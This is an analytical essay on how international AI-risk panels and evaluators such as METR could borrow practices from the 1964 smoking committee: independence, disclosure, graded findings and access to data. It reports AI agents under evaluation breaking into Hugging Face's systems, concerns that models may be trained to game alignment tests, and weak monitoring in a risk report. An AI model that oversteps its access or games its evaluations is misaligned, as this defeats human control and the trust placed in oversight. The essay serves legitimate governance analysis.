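The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN reports that the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, all UN bodies, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington writes that the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members for three years. They come from universities, private companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

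All 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity. According to its preliminary report (2026), each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source, and the UN's regulations for its experts also cover their conduct and accountability. The promise doesn't cover financial interests, so someone who works for an AI company could keep it and still have a stake in the findings.

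The panel had about three months to write this report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing the report on 1 July 2026. Members affirmed a "broad consensus", which was apparently not unanimous, and nobody had to endorse every point. Staff from the United Nations University helped draft the report and answered to the panel on its content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other support.

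The panel's remit is wider than the Safety Report's because it also covers the benefits of AI. The panel reported that AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It added that this worked because a care network already existed to treat patients. On risk, it wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

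The panel is supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", though it does not always follow this rule. Its July report says that "Proactive investment is needed" to make AI serve more languages and cultures, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General "may help".

The panel has since published two short thematic briefs. The second, released in November, covers how countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that countries can use existing systems or adapt openly available ones. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, from the UN network UNIN, also reports the brief's warning that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York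 in May 2027.

### Loss of control after the summer of 2026

The first brief, of 21 September, concerned an incident that the Safety Report could not have covered. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These are essentially the same three conditions as in February. He said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

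This seems to contradict the February finding that AI lacked the necessary capabilities, but the two bodies define loss of control differently. The UN panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Safety Report also requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. Because people did stop the break-in, it fits the UN panel's definition much better than the Safety Report's.

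The incident was still strong evidence on the second and third conditions, because it showed agents misbehaving outside a laboratory test when they had the opportunity. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but neither did it treat its uncertainty as evidence of safety.

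### Too close to governments?

The United States has been the UN panel's most prominent critic. According to the Inquirer, the US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The representative also objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the members were chosen.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has said the 40 members were chosen through an independent review of more than 2,600 candidates. This only partly answers the charge, because it does not explain why these 40 were chosen over the rest. The members' promise to refuse instructions is a better answer to the fear of government control, if they keep it.

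Other states supported the panel but worried about its independence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Britain said trust in the panel's independence and rigour was essential to its legitimacy.

Governments also want to influence what the panel studies. At the same meeting, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and resources) as a "core issue". Nine months later the panel made this the subject of its second brief. That is weak evidence of Chinese influence, since many developing countries have the same interest and the panel's mandate covers the opportunities of AI.

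Some government involvement may be unavoidable. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

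### Too close to industry, too alarmed or too cautious?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* called for a main expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three industry-linked experts in each working group. The UN instead appointed members from private companies and governments to the panel itself. These appointments give the panel more practical knowledge of how companies build AI, but make it easier to question members' motives.

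People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to Bengio's own statements. On 23 September, two days after the UN panel's first brief, he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he also accused the leading companies of offering no convincing technical solutions to risks they themselves call catastrophic.

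The reports he has led are more restrained than his own statements. The 2026 Safety Report includes the views of experts who consider catastrophe implausible, and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. But the 2024 rules gave him the final decision on the wording and the choice of writers, so his critics have some reason to doubt how separate the report is from his views. He has less control at the UN because he shares the chair with the journalist Maria Ressa and the 40 members issue their findings jointly.

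The opposite complaint, that the panels are too cautious, also has some basis. The Safety Report stated in February that current AI posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and within months the UN panel was describing the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. The report's wording is defensible, because it was discussing a much more severe outcome and had said that the relevant abilities were improving. But a minister who read only the first half of the finding would have been poorly prepared for that summer's events.

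Agreement between the two bodies should not count as two independent verdicts. Bengio leads both, and three other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, are listed as contributors to the Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, is listed too.

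## Which parts of the 1964 procedure would help a panel on AI risk?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has compared outside evaluators of AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He named METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, as a suitable evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) judged METR by the standards for accountants and concluded that it fell short. Neither proposes the 1964 committee as a model. The comparison with the committee is an inference from the historical record, as are the judgments about which of its features a panel on AI should copy.

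### An industry veto

The tobacco companies could have vetoed any member of the committee and did not, so they could not easily call its verdict biased. A panel on AI risk could benefit from the same protection, since the United States has already objected to how the UN chose the 40 experts on its AI panel.

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI companies do not all want the same verdict. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. If a panel found AI dangerous, Anthropic's earlier approval of its members would therefore do little to persuade a sceptic. Approval from companies and governments that think the danger is exaggerated would do more. A reassuring verdict would be more convincing if people who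 fear AI had been able to veto the panel's members.

There are also too many interested parties to let each one strike names. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 Safety Report and 29 nations nominated advisers. If each of these 47 struck a random 3% of a list of 155 candidates, about 24% of the list (0.97 to the 47th power), or 37 people, would remain, too few to fill the UN panel's 40 seats.

A right to object, without a veto, would keep much of the benefit. The organisers could publish the proposed names, let anyone object with reasons within a few weeks, and then decide whom to appoint. A company that had raised no objection would find it awkward to complain later. Some might object to every name so that they could still complain later, but their objections would be public.

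### Excluding people with public positions

The 1962 rule would remove Bengio from both AI panels, along with Safety Report advisers whose views differ as much as Geoffrey Hinton's and Arvind Narayanan's. It would also exclude Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has publicly argued that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

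Terry could do without the leading experts because most of the evidence on smoking was in print. Much of the evidence on AI is inside companies, and specialists still disagree about how to read it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Panelists new to the field would have to judge those methods while the models kept changing.

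A panel could divide the work instead. People with known views would keep writing the reviews, and a small group with no public position on AI would judge a few of the main findings. Its members might be statisticians, epidemiologists or engineers who investigate accidents. They could question experts from both sides in public, which the 1964 committee considered but never did. This would add months, so it would suit only findings that will still matter a year later.

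The 1962 rule also did not cover financial ties, which allowed Maurice Seevers to join the committee after consulting for a tobacco company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a better test, under which the people who assess its models should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The UN panel's members promise only to refuse instructions, so the panel would benefit from a similar rule.

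A panel that checked its members only for financial ties would miss other kinds. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. But Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. A panel might lose many of its best-informed members if it excluded everyone with friends at an AI company. It could instead publish its members' ties and keep those who have them out of the final judgment.

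### Findings without recommendations

Both AI panels already separate findings from policy. This separation lets people who disagree about regulation agree on facts, and it gives a government that dislikes a proposed law less reason to attack the science. The drawback in 1964 was that nobody had planned Phase II, which never took place as agreed. The AI panels hand their findings to governments that have not committed to act on them.

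Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which findings would require action. Anthropic already has an "early warning threshold" for the risk that AI will automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could reach that finding without recommending a policy, and a panel could do the same with thresholds set by governments. But the panel's members would know what action each finding would require, which might tempt some of them to slant their findings.

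### Stated criteria and graded wording

The 1964 committee showed readers how it reasoned by listing five criteria, but it set no thresholds, and it used phrases such as "a major cause" that mixed the size of an effect with the certainty of the finding. A panel on AI risk would do better to copy the four grades in the Surgeon General's 2004 report, which describe only how well the evidence supports a causal claim.

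The panel could also grade a conclusion separately from a company's argument for it. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. Reporting only that METR agreed would have hidden how little of the support came from Anthropic's argument.

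One argument against fixing criteria now is Cotra's warning that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A panel that made a good score its criterion would reward this. It could instead ask about the kind of evidence it has, such as whether anyone outside the company repeated the test or whether the model could tell that it was being tested. It should choose these questions before it sees the results, which the 1964 committee did not do.

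### Approval without dissent

Parascandola and colleagues note that the 1964 committee produced no minority report. The tobacco companies therefore had no dissenting member to quote against the verdict, but the lack of a minority report also hid the quarrel over the cancer chapter.

Unanimity is much harder to reach in a larger group. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a conclusion, a panel of 40 will accept it unanimously only 1.5% of the time, compared with 35% for a panel of ten. Even if each member's chance were 98%, all 40 would agree less than half the time. A panel of 40 that insisted on unanimity would probably agree only on very weak wording.

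METR reported disagreement more informatively in its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team thought the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. The team added that it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the old one. A minister can plan better with that range than with a statement vague enough for everyone to sign. An AI panel could require unanimity for two or three headline findings and, for the rest, publish the number of dissenters and their reasons.

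### Access to unpublished data

Researchers gave the committee its best unpublished evidence, especially Hammond, whose second study covered 448,000 men. His employer, the American Cancer Society, had already blamed cigarettes, so readers had reason to check his figures. The committee printed the observed and expected deaths from each study, so anyone could calculate the ratio between them. But when Parascandola and colleagues re-examined the evidence four decades later, they could not get the raw data from some of the prospective studies.

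The tobacco companies never gave the committee full access to their research. Anthropic gave METR much more access in 2026, when three METR staff read its internal risk report for a review published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

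In a separate assessment from mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's data on AI research. It saw test scores and training figures for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but did not ask to use the models itself. This access corrected a misleading impression from August, when Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

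Readers of METR's findings could not check them in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say which findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

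| | Hammond's second study | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the data | A charity that had blamed cigarettes | The company under assessment |
| Who saw it before publication | The committee | METR |
| What the public got | Observed and expected deaths | Conclusions, some estimates and a list of redactions |
| Could readers check the main result? | Yes, from the printed totals | Only in part |

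The redactions matter because the public evidence leaves open how much Anthropic's progress sped up. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score found that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader could not tell from that analysis alone whether progress had become slightly faster or nearly three times as fast. METR was more confident partly because of evidence that the reader could not see.

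Anthropic has some reason for secrecy, because a rival might use training data to build a more powerful model. Publishing Hammond's death counts carried no comparable risk. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

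The terms for future reviews are better. Dmytro Syzov reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) that an agreement gives six METR researchers about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, so that access would rest on law rather than Anthropic's goodwill.

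An AI panel should seek access like METR's and, as the committee did, publish enough summary data for readers to recalculate each main result. Where publishing the data would be dangerous, an independent second team could examine the same evidence and report whether it agrees. The panel could also give a lower grade to any finding that depends on evidence nobody else has seen.

### Does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

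Lilienfeld thought it quite impractical to assign children at random to smoke. But researchers can assign people at random to use AI, because they can study the relevant laboratory skills without letting anyone make something harmful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

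The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone, without written protocols, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

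| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 425 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial does rule out an effect as large as smoking's effect on lung cancer. If AI had multiplied the success rate by ten, about 51 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

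Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they planned that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. Among people who attended nearly every session, AI users did significantly better at growing cells. The researchers could have presented this as their main result if they had not registered their main outcome before the trial began.

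The 1964 criteria need some changes to fit an experiment. The temporal relationship is clear, because participants got access to AI before they attempted the core tasks. Strength matters less for ruling out confounding, because random assignment tends to balance the groups. The committee rightly hesitated over a ratio of 1.7 for coronary disease, but a ratio of 1.4 from a large enough trial would be good evidence of a causal effect. Strength still matters for judging how much danger the effect adds. Specificity helps little, because a tool that helps with many kinds of work may still help with a dangerous one.

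Under the coherence criterion, it is puzzling that the novices gained little from AI models that outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or ask the right questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

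Consistency is the hardest criterion to apply. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants at most, so researchers need to repeat the trial, but a new trial would test new models. Hong and colleagues began with Anthropic's Opus 4. By the time they published in February 2026, Anthropic was assessing the risks of Opus 4.6, and by the autumn it had reached Opus 5.5. If a second trial found a large effect, both results could be right because the trials had tested different models. Cigarettes changed slowly enough that the 1964 committee could still use studies from the early 1950s.

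On the 2004 scale, the evidence is inadequate to decide whether mid-2025 models help novices complete the whole sequence. The evidence that they help novices get further through the steps is suggestive but not sufficient. Neither grade applies to current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. To follow the trend, a panel would need a series of trials, each with the same tasks and an internet-only group.

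The panel should also look at who pays for the studies it reviews. One funder of this trial, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies, and it had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment left little room for bias.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

Some people claim that future AI systems could kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control. No such event has occurred, so a panel would have no cases to compare and no mortality ratio to calculate.

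| Criterion | Can a panel apply it to a future catastrophe? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Not to the outcome | Whether different laboratories find the same dangerous behaviour |
| Strength | No | How often and how severely models misbehave in tests |
| Specificity | No | None |
| Temporal relationship | No | Whether warning signs appear as abilities grow |
| Coherence | Yes, but it proves little alone | Whether each step of the argument fits what is known |

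The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 50%, four years would pass without one about 6% of the time. Future systems will also be more capable than those used so far.

The evidence would have to concern Bengio's three conditions for losing control of AI (goal, capability and environment), each of which researchers can study in existing systems. Tests and real incidents show what models do when they get the opportunity, and attempts to break safeguards show how well people can contain the models. METR's work on the speed of AI research helps researchers estimate how soon more dangerous abilities might arrive.

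Evidence from AI incidents resembles Auerbach's slides of damaged airways in smokers who did not have cancer. The committee could call the worst damage "probably premalignant" because pathologists had also seen it in people with cancer. Nobody has seen an AI incident develop into a catastrophe, so a panel cannot know which incidents are early stages of one.

Combining the conditions into one probability gives a very uncertain answer. If their chances are 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 1%. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. The calculation is still useful for showing which estimate matters most and what research would narrow it.

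Expert forecasts would have to fill some of the gaps, and their recent record is mixed. Experts in Hong and colleagues' study predicted that AI users would complete the core tasks five times as often as they did. In the other direction, Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. A panel that relies on forecasts should therefore publish them with wide ranges and later check them against what happens.

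The panel should also say which systems and which period a finding covers. METR could judge that the models of 15 July posed a low risk because it had evidence about what they could do. A claim about models that nobody has built needs more assumptions, and a single grade for "AI risk" would hide that difference.

### The case against comparing AI with cigarettes

Critics of the comparison can argue that the 1964 procedure succeeded because the evidence was already overwhelming. The committee had 1,833 lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers in seven studies, and cigarettes hardly changed while it worked. On this view, the same procedure would add nothing to a panel's judgement about a future catastrophe except the prestige of the 1964 report. It could even do harm, because a panel that demanded equally strong evidence could not reach a finding until the catastrophe had happened. The committee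 recognised only 4 of the 13 causal links that the Surgeon General later accepted. Later reports could correct those omissions, but a similar mistake about an AI catastrophe might be impossible to correct.

Much of the 1964 procedure dealt with trust, so it could help even a panel that has little evidence. Earlier panels had used much the same evidence on lung cancer, and most Americans had not believed them. Rules about who sits on a panel, what it discloses and how it words its findings matter more when the evidence is thin, because readers then depend more on the panel's judgment. Thin evidence is also much less of a problem for present harms, because researchers can run trials on biology, count cyberattacks and measure changes in employment.

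The committee's rules on membership and disclosure would still help a panel on AI risk, but its standard of proof is less suited to a possible catastrophe. Lilienfeld's 1957 approach is more useful there than the committee's five criteria, because he separated the evidence needed to justify preventive action from the evidence needed to treat a cause as proved. An AI panel could report that the evidence falls well short of proof and still tell governments whether it is strong enough to justify precautions.
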